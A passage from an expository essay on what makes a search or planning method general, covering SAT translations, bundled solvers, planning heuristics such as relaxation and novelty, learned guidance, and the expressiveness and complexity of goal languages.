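In each row, the left bracket rules out both nodes being blue and the right bracket rules out both being red. The solver might return x true, y false, z true, which translates back into X red, Y blue, Z red. An extra edge from X to Z would add (x or z) and (not x or not z). All three nodes would then need different colours, but there are only two, so the solver would report that no setting works.

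The solver has no information about graphs or colours. Whoever wrote the translator supplied that information, and a translator can supply much more, including the answer. Two-colouring is easy enough for the translator to solve by itself. It could colour one node red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on through each connected part of the graph, then check whether any edge joins two nodes of the same colour. If none does, it could output the satisfiable formula "p", and otherwise the unsatisfiable formula "p and not p". The SAT solver would then give the right answer for every graph, although the translator had already found it.

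As far as anyone knows, this trick doesn't work with three colours. Three-colouring is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a translator that always solved it quickly would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Most experts think that is false. If they are right, a quick translator has to leave the hard part to the solver, and we can credit the solver with solving it.

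Other translations take some ingenuity to find. Geffner describes one for goal recognition, where an observer sees an agent make a few moves on a grid and wants to know which of several targets it is heading for. For each target, a planner finds the shortest plan that fits the observed moves and the shortest plan that doesn't. The shorter the first is relative to the second, the likelier the target. With ten targets, that takes twenty runs of an ordinary planner. Another translation handles problems with hidden pits and monsters. It replaces each fact with two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". The planner then assumes convenient sensor readings and plans again whenever a reading turns out differently. The planner's code stays the same in both cases, but researchers had to invent the translations.

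A person needs to write a translation only once for a whole class of problems. The colouring translation, for example, works for any graph, and the machine needs no help after that. This is a good reason to credit the generality to the solver, rather than to the translator or the person, for classes that somebody has already translated, but not for new ones.

A stricter proposal counts the translation as part of the process. A SAT solver with a graph-colouring translator is then a process for colouring graphs, and translators for nine other classes of problem would bring its coverage to ten classes, not all of NP. It is hard to decide which human help should count against a process, because every process gets some, and none would be general if all of it counted. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, gave their language models two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common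 mistakes.

A reasonable compromise is to count only what someone must add for each new class of problems. For a SAT solver that is a translation program, for a planner it is a file describing the actions, and for a language model it may be a paragraph of English. Language models could also reduce this work for solvers. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining the models' ability to work from informal, incomplete descriptions with the guarantees of classical planners. A person would then only have to describe the problem, and the machine would translate it.

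### What counts as unrelated?

Suppose three wedding guests, X, Y and Z, must be seated at two tables, and Y cannot share a table with X or Z. This problem translates into the same logical formula as the three-node graph. The SAT solver therefore receives the same input for seating and graph colouring, so solving both shows no more generality than solving one, even though the problems look unrelated. Surface differences such as names and stories are therefore weak evidence of generality.

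Differences in structure matter more, but they are harder to define. A good guide is how long the translation from one problem to the other has to be and how much computation it needs. This is better than calling two problems alike whenever one can be translated into the other, because then the hardest problems in NP would all be alike.

Another way to measure how related two problems are is by how much information their solutions share, in Achille and Soatto's sense. By this measure, two problems are unrelated if solving one doesn't help solve the other. The ones-and-twos task and Towers of Hanoi look nothing alike, but they count as related because practice on the first helped OOPS with the second.

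Taken strictly, though, this definition undermines the criterion. If two problems share no useful information, nothing a system learns from one can help with the other. The system can reuse its machinery for proposing and checking candidates, but otherwise it can do no better than keep a separate solution for each problem. Success on both would then be poor evidence of a shared method. Useful test problems must differ in surface and structure but still have something in common that a general method could exploit.

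### A bundle of solvers behind a switch

A program could contain a thousand narrow solvers and a switch that detects the type of problem and calls the right one. It would pass any test limited to those thousand types.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, describes a system that could learn many tasks without generalizing across them. PowerPlay invents its own tasks. It repeatedly searches for a new task that its current problem solver can't do, along with a change to the solver that lets it do the new task and all the old ones. In a very simple version, each task has a number that calls a piece of code reserved for that task. New code never changes old code, so the system keeps its old skills. But Schmidhuber notes that this version doesn't immediately generalize across tasks, because each new number initially calls a new piece of code.

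Bundles can also score very well. In general video game competitions, programs have to play many different arcade-style games, and different algorithms win different games, so an entrant can gain by including several algorithms and choosing among them. In the planning results above, a switch that always picked the best of the three planners for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 more than the best single planner. With Gemini as a fourth option, it would solve 282. Choosing this way requires hindsight about which planner suits which domain, but a table with eight rows could store that information for all eight domains. If generality were judged by total score, the most general system on this benchmark would be a lookup table that selects among existing programs.

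The simplest test for a bundle of specialized solvers is to hold out whole classes of problems. A bundle of a thousand solvers, one for each class, is useless on class 1,001 unless that class closely resembles one of the others. The tester has to know what the makers put in, which is easy for a hand-written program but hard for a model trained on much of the internet. For example, new Sokoban levels with random names are not a held-out class if the model still recognizes Sokoban.

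Description length is another test. In an invented example, a thousand narrow solvers, one per problem class, take 10,000 bits each, or 10 million in total, and each new class adds another 10,000. A planner might take 500,000 bits plus 1,000 for each domain description, or 1.5 million bits for the same thousand classes. The important difference is how much each new class adds. The test works poorly on large networks. The language model DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory, which would hold about a million one-megabyte programs, so its size can't rule out a bundle of narrow solvers. There is also no general procedure for finding out how far a network could be compressed.

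Looking for shared components may be more informative. For every component of its solver, PowerPlay can keep a list of the tasks whose solutions use it. Schmidhuber introduced these lists to save time, because after a change only the tasks on the affected lists need retesting. The lists would also reveal a solver that is really a bundle of separate solvers, since almost every component would serve a single task. But separate solvers could also share components, such as a routine for reading input or adding numbers, without sharing a search. The components that matter are the ones that propose candidates, evaluate them and decide what to try next.

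Schmidhuber gives a reason to expect some sharing in any system with limited storage. Once the storage is full, PowerPlay can add skills only by compressing old ones, so that one short piece of code serves several tasks. Sharing will often start earlier, because solutions that mostly reuse existing code are easier to find. But PowerPlay also favors changes that are quick to check, such as those that affect few earlier tasks. Limited storage therefore makes a pure bundle less likely, but a partly shared one is still possible.

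### One model, 4,000 mathematics problems

People now use a single language model to prove theorems, write software and answer questions about biology. This is a stronger form of reuse than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess and Go but trained a separate network for each. Statements about generality often blur the difference between reusing a trained model and reusing a training method. When an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation at test time, not narrow methods, in a post that Simon Willison quotes. Wei was describing how OpenAI built the model, and general methods can still produce a narrow model.

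The largest published test of a single model within one field came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics. They fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%, and 42% come with complete computer-checkable proofs. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

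Within mathematics, one trained model handled a great variety of problems with little or no tailoring to each. The problems were open, so it can't have found its solutions by repeating known answers.

The model passed fewer than 372 separate tests. The best-known result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure, so it is not evidence of what that procedure can do. Leech and colleagues also note that four other papers in the release cite this result, and that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers depends on two other new results. Since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, outsiders can't check how much help the other prompts contained.

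The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argued that the release left "zero idea of how generalizable the result is outside math", because OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure nor the training. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of synthetic data and a proof checker, with no generality at all. He also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate, although the figure of 4,000 attempts gives some indication of it. His main point still holds. A proof checker can provide unlimited practice with reliable feedback, and so can automatic tests for much of software. Most of biology has nothing similar, because checking an idea takes a laboratory, so success there would be harder to explain by that kind of training.

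Even if the model did equally well in all three fields, it might be choosing well from a large repertoire of techniques rather than running one search. Its failures could help distinguish the two. A model that relies mainly on one search should fail mostly on harder problems, whatever their field, while a model with a repertoire should do well on problems that suit its techniques and badly on others of similar difficulty. Breaking down all 4,000 attempts by field and difficulty would help show which pattern holds. Someone with access to the model could also disable parts of the network that seem to guide its search for proofs and check whether its planning and programming get worse too.

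## How can a search guide itself on a problem it has not seen?

Breadth-first search can run on any graph, but it uses the goal only to recognize a solution. Computer scientists call such a search blind. Blind search works on small problems and fails on slightly larger ones, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem. There are 58,941,091 ways to stack ten labelled blocks on a table, and a computer can check them all. For twenty blocks there are about 3.3 × 10^20 ways, and checking them at a billion per second would take about 10,000 years.

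Some problems have too many possible first moves for blind search to handle. One test problem used in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) allows 46,703,541 different opening actions.

A programmer can supply guidance, such as "put every block on the table first", but then the search is specialized for blocks. A general search has to compute its guidance from the problem's description or learn it from earlier problems.

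### Relaxation: solving an easier problem first

Relaxation means dropping some of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using the cost of that solution to estimate the cost of solving the original.

In the nine-cell maze, the natural constraint to drop is the walls. Without walls, the distance from any cell to I is the number of rows plus the number of columns separating the two cells, so A is 4 moves away. A* adds this estimate to the number of moves already made and always extends the path with the lowest total. On an open grid with the goal ten cells to the east, a first move east gives a total of 10 and a first move west gives 12, so A* goes east first. Removing walls never makes a route longer, so the estimate is never too high, which guarantees that A* finds a shortest route.

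In the nine-cell maze, the estimate is useless. Every path from A that doesn't double back goes only right or down, so each move adds one to the moves made and takes one off the estimate. Every such path therefore has a total of 4, including the dead ends. This maze is hard because of its walls, which the relaxation ignores.

Planners need a constraint that they can drop in any domain. The usual choice is to pretend that actions never undo facts, so that anything true stays true. Take a problem with three blocks, where a move puts an uncovered block on the table or on another uncovered block:

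```
Start        Goal

              B
B             A
A   C         C
```

The shortest plan has three moves: B to the table, A onto C, B onto A. In the relaxed problem, two are enough. Moving B to the table uncovers A, which can then go onto C. B still counts as on A, because that was true at the start and no move undoes it. The estimate is therefore 2, one fewer than the real plan needs.

To choose a first move, a planner makes the same estimate for each state it could reach:

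| First move | Relaxed estimate afterwards | Moves really needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B to the table | 2 | 2 |
| B onto C | 2 | 3 |
| C onto B | 3 | 4 |

The estimate correctly ranks moving C onto B last, since that move buries A deeper. It gives the other two moves the same value, although moving B onto C is a mistake. The tie arises because in the relaxed problem B can go straight back onto A without covering it.

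The relaxed problem is easy because facts only accumulate. The planner lists the facts that are true now, adds every fact that some action could make true, and repeats until the list contains the whole goal. It then traces back which actions it needed. With ten blocks there are 110 possible facts: 90 of the form "X is on Y", ten saying that a block is on the table and ten saying that a block is uncovered, so the list must stop growing within 110 rounds. Nothing in the procedure is specific to blocks. Finding the *shortest* relaxed plan can still be hard, so planners settle for one they can build quickly. *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2023) reports that most heuristics in classical planning are based on such relaxed plans.

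### Novelty: keeping only what is new

IW(1), the planner that played Atari games, discards any state that doesn't make some fact true for the first time. IW(k) discards any state that doesn't make some combination of up to k facts true for the first time. As on Atari, the search can keep at most one state per combination. Ten blocks give 110 single facts and 110 × 109 / 2 = 5,995 pairs, so IW(2) keeps at most 6,105 of the 58,941,091 states. With twenty blocks, the limit rises to only 88,410.

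The search might discard a state it needs. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, introduced a measure called width that can be used to identify when this can't happen. A goal's width is the smallest number k for which there is a chain of combinations, each of at most k facts, that meets three conditions. The first combination is true at the start. Adding one action to any shortest plan for a combination gives a shortest plan for the next. Every shortest plan for the last combination is also a shortest plan for the goal.

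If a goal has width k, IW(k) finds a shortest plan in time that grows roughly as the number of facts to the power k. Nobody has to know the width beforehand, since the planner can try k = 1, then k = 2, and so on.

Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that any single-fact goal has a width of at most 2 in Blocksworld, in a package-delivery domain and in sliding-tile puzzles, whatever the size of the problem. For example, to put block X onto block Y in another tower, it's enough to track two facts: how far down the first tower has been uncovered, and how far down the second.

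An experiment on other domains split problems from planning competitions into 37,921 problems with one goal fact each and allowed two hours per problem. IW solved 34,627 of them, breadth-first search solved 8,762, and a search guided by a relaxation heuristic solved 34,849. IW uses the goal only to check whether it has been reached, yet it solved almost as many problems as the heuristic search, whose guidance was calculated from the goal.

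IW's overall success rate of 91% is somewhat inflated, because 21,859 of the problems come from a single domain in which IW(1) solves every problem. Without that domain, the rate is 79%. Still, in 26 of the 37 domains, no problem needed combinations of more than two facts. The main exceptions were a bartending domain, where 91% of the problems needed larger combinations, and one version of a scheduling domain called OpenStacks, where all of them did.

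The restriction to single-fact goals is serious. In the three-block problem, IW(1) reaches the state where A is on C and B is on the table. Moving B onto A would complete the goal. But B was on A at the start, and A is already on C, so the resulting state contains no new fact and IW(1) discards it. IW(2) keeps it because those two facts have never been true together. Goals with more facts can require larger combinations, and then the reduction in search disappears. With ten blocks, there are about 122 million combinations of five facts, more than the number of states.

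Lipovetzky and Geffner got around this by running IW until one more goal fact became true, then restarting from that state. This method solved 819 of 1,150 complete competition problems, against 789 for the search with the relaxation heuristic. It can get stuck if it commits to a state from which it can't reach the rest of the goal. Using novelty and relaxation together works better than using either alone. A planner that combined them with a count of unmet subgoals solved 1,020 problems, compared with 965 without the relaxation heuristic and 902 without novelty.

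### Novelty on Atari games

To relax a problem, a planner needs a written description of what each action requires and changes. Geffner points out that novelty pruning doesn't need this description if the planner can try the actions in a simulator. This is why it works on video games.

Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, gave the planner only the picture on the screen, which is what a human player sees. With half a second per move, plain IW(1) equalled or beat a human tester in only 7 of 49 games, because a breadth-first search doesn't look far enough ahead in that time. A variant that follows one sequence of moves at a time did much better. With a heavy penalty for losing a life, and with novelty judged separately for different scores, it equalled or beat the human in 25 games, compared with 23 for DQN, the trained network. It outscored DQN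 in 26 games and scored lower in 23. With 32 seconds per move, it equalled or beat the human in 37.

The comparison with DQN isn't entirely fair, because the planner could try out moves in the simulator before making them and DQN could not. Bandres and colleagues also accept that the penalty for losing a life is less fair in comparisons with learning programs than with humans. The planner's pruning rule was general, but what counted as new depended on 20.6 million screen features that earlier researchers had modelled on the design of DQN's network.

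A network can also learn to guide the search. *Improving width-based planning with compact policies* (2018) added a trained network to IW(1) to suggest moves and supply the features. On four games, it used one to three seconds per move and clearly outperformed earlier planners that worked from pixels, including one given 32 seconds per move.

### Are good heuristics tied to one goal?

Planners compute their guidance with methods that people designed. In the comments on his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth) and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed whether a trained network would develop anything similar. The post proposes that engineers find the search process inside a network, find the network's own concept of what the engineers want, and make that concept the target of the search. But if the search depends on heuristics that suit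 only the old goal, changing the target would leave it with the wrong guidance.

A network that can afford 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, so most of its work must be deciding which plans to consider. Shah described the heuristics used in A* as "incredibly specific to the setting and goal", and expected more powerful ones to be even more specialized. If a system only ever pursues one goal, training would probably fill it with shortcuts for that goal.

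Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search could in principle aim to keep pawns rather than win, but its rules of thumb for judging moves and its endgame tables would need replacing because both are designed for winning.

Wentworth replied that relaxation produces heuristics automatically. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a distance estimate for any start and any destination. He also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal, because the same few constraints, such as time and money, limit most of what people do in a given environment. In his example, someone with a full calendar benefits from looking for a free slot first, whether they are planning a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the shops.

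Shah and Wentworth turned out to be picturing different systems. Shah's was a network that is itself a search for one fixed goal, while Wentworth's was a network containing a search routine that the rest of the system calls with many different subgoals. Shah agreed that the objection about efficiency didn't clearly apply to Wentworth's kind of system, but still expected training to fit real systems closely to their own domains and leave search only a minor role.

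The planning examples support Wentworth on one point. Shah's claim is true of a finished heuristic but not of the method that generates it. In the three-block problem, the estimates 2, 2 and 3 would change with the goal, but the procedure that produced them would not. IW(k) goes further, because its pruning doesn't depend on the goal at all.

However, Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's later post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because one must already have some idea of which constraints to drop. Planning researchers made that choice once, for all domains, but a person with a full calendar has to notice that time is the constraint that matters. The planning results don't show how a network would learn to choose which constraints to drop.

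Shah's point about efficiency still holds. Even if general guidance is possible, training will favour specialized guidance if it works much better, so the size of the difference matters.

### Computed against learned guidance

Aichmüller and colleagues trained a separate network for each of ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each network scores the actions available in a state. The scores are uninformative at first. A version of A* uses them to search for solutions to small training problems, and the network learns from the solutions and dead ends the search finds. Better scores let the search solve harder problems, which give the network more to learn from.

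The table gives the percentage of 90 test problems solved in each domain. The first two columns use the same search algorithm, with a limit of 10,000 expanded states or one hour, and differ only in the guidance. In the third column, the system takes the action with the highest score, without any search. LAMA, the planner from the earlier comparison with Gemini, uses relaxation among other techniques.

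| Domain | Relaxation + search | Learned + search | Learned, no search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 12 | 79 | 100 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 0 | 29 | 41 | 40 |
| Ferry | 67 | 77 | 87 | 78 |
| Floortile | 8 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Rovers | 31 | 11 | 24 | 79 |
| Satellite | 67 | 33 | 61 | 100 |
| Sokoban | 34 | 32 | 14 | 44 |
| Spanner | 33 | 27 | 100 | 33 |
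| Transport | 34 | 57 | 73 | 77 |

With the same search, learned guidance did better in five domains and relaxation in the other five. Learning's lead was sometimes large, as in Blocksworld, where a network trained on problems with at most 29 blocks solved one with 488 without any search. Shah expected this kind of advantage from specialization. But in Rovers and Satellite, relaxation solved two to three times as many problems as learned guidance with the same search. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of such networks, which can't distinguish certain situations in these two domains. Averaged over all ten domains, the networks without search solved 62% of the problems, and LAMA, which needs no training, solved 62.5%.

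Searching with the learned scores often made the results worse. The network ranked the actions available in one state well, but its scores for different states weren't comparable, and A* has to compare them. Searching still more than doubled the success rate in Sokoban, where a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The networks were specialized for a domain but not for a goal. Each one takes the goal as part of its input and was trained on many goals. So a learned heuristic need not be tied to a single goal, contrary to the strongest reading of Shah's argument. But the result doesn't show what happens when a system is trained on only one goal, which was the case Shah had in mind.

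Learning also has a starting problem that relaxation doesn't. A system that learns its own guidance has to search almost blindly until its first few successes. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the search never found a solution during training, so the network had nothing to learn from and solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles. Two earlier learning methods, which allowed more search after each failure, solved all of them.

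### Beyond the training domain

The networks that Aichmüller and colleagues trained can't be used in a new domain, because they have a separate component for each type of fact. This limited testing in PushWorld, a puzzle game about pushing objects. After training on simple computer-generated levels, the system solved 48 of 63 harder levels designed by hand, but five more had to be left out because they contained a type of fact that hadn't occurred in training.

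Segovia-Aguas and colleagues searched for a short program that solves every example problem in a given set. In several domains, a few randomly generated examples were enough to find a program that works for all problems in the domain. But the program is specific to that domain, so a new domain needs a new search.

In 2018 Geffner wrote that learners can't infer a heuristic that is valid for all problems. Later systems have made some progress by changing what the network takes as input. STRIPS-HGN, from 2020, learned from the structure of the relaxed problem, and its developers tested it on domains absent from its training. GOOSE, from 2023, represents the domain's description as a graph, including what each action requires and changes. GOOSE significantly outperformed STRIPS-HGN, according to *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026).

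The same paper recounts that simple statistical models using features computed from such graphs could match or beat graph networks with a tiny fraction of the computation. But *GADAR* (2026) points out that these models need a separate dictionary of features for each domain.

*GADAR*, from October 2026, describes a single network trained on seven domains. On average, it does as well in those domains as networks trained separately for each, and it can choose actions in unseen domains without search. It learns to rank actions instead of estimating distances to the goal. A distance of 20 moves might be long in one domain and short in another, so distance estimates transfer badly between domains, while "this action is better than that one" means the same in all of them. Aichmüller and colleagues found a similar advantage within single domains, where the rankings held up better on large problems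 than the scores did.

Learned guidance can also help a search in a new domain without replacing the search. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) deals with problems in which agents must reason about what other agents know. Its learned heuristic reduced the number of states the planner explored, including in domains it wasn't trained on, although it was less effective in some domains than in others.

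A network that takes a domain description as input and returns guidance does the same job as relaxation. This weakens the contrast between Wentworth's general methods and Shah's tuned heuristics, since training can produce something in between, a method for generating heuristics that works best on domains like those it was trained on. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on johnswentworth's post, suggested testing for this by checking whether a system creates new heuristics for new kinds of problems or keeps reusing a few old ones.

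## Which goals can be stated to the search?

A planner can only compute guidance towards a goal that someone has written down for it. Under one proposal, how general a search is depends only on the range of goals it can take as input. johnswentworth's definition is close to this but gives no way to measure the range. For simple goal languages, one can count the goals.

### A ladder of goals

Three yes-or-no facts describe the cleaning robot from the first section: whether it is in the left room, whether the left room is clean, and whether the right room is clean. The table shows how many goals someone could set using such facts.

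| Kind of goal | Example | With n facts | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact state | Robot in the left room, both rooms clean | 2^n | 8 | 1,024 |
| A conjunction of facts | Both rooms clean | 3^n | 27 | 59,049 |
| Any set of states | Exactly one room clean | 2^(2^n) | 256 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that a conjunction setting every fact to true or false describes one state, while a conjunction setting only some facts describes a set of states. There are 3^n conjunctions over n facts because each fact can be required to be true, required to be false, or left open. "Exactly one room clean" can't be written as a conjunction because it covers four states and no fact has the same value in all four.

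The maze path-finder is on the top rung because its goal function can return true for any set of nodes. But most goals on that rung are unusable because they take too many bits to describe. A conjunction over 20 facts fits into 32 bits, while most sets of states over 20 facts need about a million, because, like most functions in the No Free Lunch average, they have no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

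The form of a goal also affects how well a search can pursue it. A planner that uses relaxation reads the goal's facts and works out how to achieve them. It can't do that if the goal is a true-or-false function that it can call but not inspect. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Learning methods usually treat the reward function as a black box, although in most applications a user wrote its code and could show it to the agent.

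### Goals about whole histories

Suppose a robot should visit room A, then room B, and never enter room C. This goal is a condition on the robot's whole history. A set of final states can't express it, because a robot that went through C can end up in the same state as one that didn't. There are far more histories than states. If any of the robot's eight states could follow any state, including itself, there would be 64 histories of two states and 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) sets of those histories.

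Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such conditions. It adds the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The example becomes

eventually (A and eventually B), and always not C

and every history makes this formula either true or false. LTL can also describe goals that never end, such as Geffner's example "visit rooms 5 and 7 forever".

A reward machine, by contrast, keeps a small amount of memory and pays out rewards as the history unfolds. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite set of machine states with a starting state, a rule for moving between them depending on which facts currently hold, and a reward for each move. The example needs four machine states, two of which end the task:

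| Machine state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | go to "waiting for B" | stay | go to "failed" |
| Waiting for B | stay | go to "done", reward 1 | go to "failed" |

Toro Icarte and Klassen point out that these machines can express loops, sequences and conditionals. The machines can't count without limit because they have finitely many states.

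An arbitrary function that assigns a number to each complete history is even more general. LTL formulas and reward machines are both special cases of this. An LTL formula assigns a history 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, and a reward machine assigns it the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

### A task that no step-by-step reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which is simpler than any of these and depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected total of such a reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and proved that some tasks can't be conveyed to a learner through a Markov reward alone.

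Their smallest examples have two states and two actions. To make one concrete, suppose a robot moves back and forth between a left and a right room and plays a high or a low tone each time it enters one. The state records only which room it is in. The task is to play a different tone in each room, and it doesn't matter which room gets which. In the left room, a high tone earns reward p and a low tone earns q. In the right room, the rewards are r and s, respectively.

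| Left | Right | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Yes | p + s |
| Low | High | Yes | q + r |
| High | High | No | p + r |
| Low | Low | No | q + s |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to p + q + r + s, and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks r and s by the same factor in every row.

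*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, in general, a Markov reward can make exactly a given set of policies optimal only if listing the allowed actions for each state separately fully describes that set. Any mixture of two optimal policies is then optimal too. This rules out "always go in the same direction" as a goal on a grid, because mixing "always go left" with "always go up" can produce a policy that goes left in one cell and up in the next. It also rules out making "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

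Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, they found sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithms can quickly tell whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and no single reward that works in all of them. Someone who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to state the task as a reward.

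The limit is less serious if one may change the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple way of constructing a new state removes the counterexample. For instance, if the robot's state also records the last tone, a reward of 1 for playing the other tone expresses the task. Abel and colleagues deliberately kept the environment fixed, so their theorem concerns what a reward can express when somebody else has already chosen the state.

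### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They treat an objective as a ranking of policies from best to worst. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table lists five of the formalisms, each with a ranking it can't produce.

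| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected total of discounted step rewards | Different tones above equal tones |
| Reward machine | The same, with rewards that also depend on the machine's state | Never entering C above any risk of entering it, with all such risks tied |
| LTL | Probability that the formula is true | Three fixed plans in first, second and third place, when actions have predictable results |
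| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | One policy above another that differs from it only early on |
| Function over histories | Expected value of the number assigned to the history | "At least 50% likely to succeed", with no preference for more |

The entry for reward machines is the least obvious. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of entering C at each step. The chance that it has avoided C is 37% after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000, and it tends to zero. Under the LTL goal "always not C", this policy therefore scores 0, as does every other policy with a constant risk of entering C, however small, while a policy with no risk scores 1. A reward machine's scores can't jump like this, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected discounted reward only slightly.

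The formalisms can't be ranked in a single order from least to most expressive. Reward machines, LTL, limit average rewards and two others can each express a task that the other four can't. Only one formalism can express every task, and it does so by definition, because the user writes out the complete ranking of policies. For an agent with ten states and four actions, that means ranking more than a million policies, even counting only deterministic ones.

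Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They prove the claim about expressiveness for the formalisms people use in practice, but the claim about optimization is partly a guess. They suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general, but they didn't study this and list it as a limitation.

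### What a richer language costs

Planning researchers have studied in detail how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a plan exists. They sort problems into classes by the time or memory needed. NP is the class that SAT solvers handle. PSPACE allows any amount of time, but the memory used can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. EXP allows time that grows exponentially, roughly like 2^n, EXPSPACE allows that much memory, and 2-EXP allows time like 2^(2^n). A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

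| What the problem description allows | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions, a fixed limit on the plan's length | NP-complete |
| The same without the limit (classical planning) | PSPACE-complete |
| Unpredictable actions, everything observable | EXP-complete |
| Unknown start, nothing observable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unpredictable actions, some facts observable | 2-EXP-complete |

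Geffner gives the first two results and the last, which Rintanen (2004) proved in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*. Rintanen also explains how the others fit together. The first jump comes from the length of plans. A plan of limited length is quick to check, which puts that problem in NP, but without the limit a short description can require an enormously long plan, as with 30 discs in Towers of Hanoi. The later jumps come from uncertainty. An agent that can't observe its state must track all the states it might be in. With n facts there are 2^(2^n) such sets of states, the same count as on the top rung of the ladder. When actions are also unpredictable, the plan needs a branch for every outcome.

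The last three rows require the plan to succeed with certainty. If a plan only has to succeed with at least some given probability, and the agent can't observe everything, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. (Some forms of hierarchical planning are undecidable as well.)

All these results assume a compact description, which lists facts and actions instead of every state. When every state is written out as a graph, classical planning is ordinary path-finding and takes little time relative to the size of the graph, but the graph is exponentially larger than the description.

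Every row of the table has the same kind of goal, which is to reach a state that satisfies some condition. The rows differ in how richly they describe the world, so the table doesn't show how much harder planning becomes with richer goals. That difficulty depends on the kind of world and, less obviously, on the notation used for the goal. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) discusses a version of LTL for histories that end. Planning for goals in this version is PSPACE-complete when actions are predictable, the same complexity class as classical planning. When actions are unpredictable, it is 2-EXP-complete in the length of the goal.

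A second notation describes the history backwards from its end. In it, the example goal becomes "at some point B, and at some point before that A, and at no point C". The two notations can express exactly the same goals, but with unpredictable actions, planning for the second is only EXP-complete. The best known translation from the first notation into the second can make a formula triply exponentially longer, so the second makes planning easier only for goals that are short when written about the past, as the example is.

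Complexity classes are also a coarse way to compare planning languages. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal but some are more Equal*, proved that planning stays PSPACE-complete even in a language where computing the effect of a single action is as hard as solving a whole planning problem. They add that most benchmark problems are NP-complete or easier. They distinguish a language's computational power, meaning which problems can be encoded in it at all, from its expressive power, meaning how naturally those problems can be written down. STRIPS, the basic language of classical planning, has high computational power but little expressive power.

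### Rewriting a goal in a poorer language

A planner that accepts only conjunctions as goals can still pursue "visit A, then B, never C" if someone adds three facts to the problem to record where the agent has been: "A visited", "B visited after A" and "C visited". Entering A makes the first true, entering B makes the second true if the first already is, and entering C makes the third true. The goal becomes the conjunction "B visited after A, and not C visited", and the planner's code doesn't change. Computer scientists call this kind of rewriting compilation.

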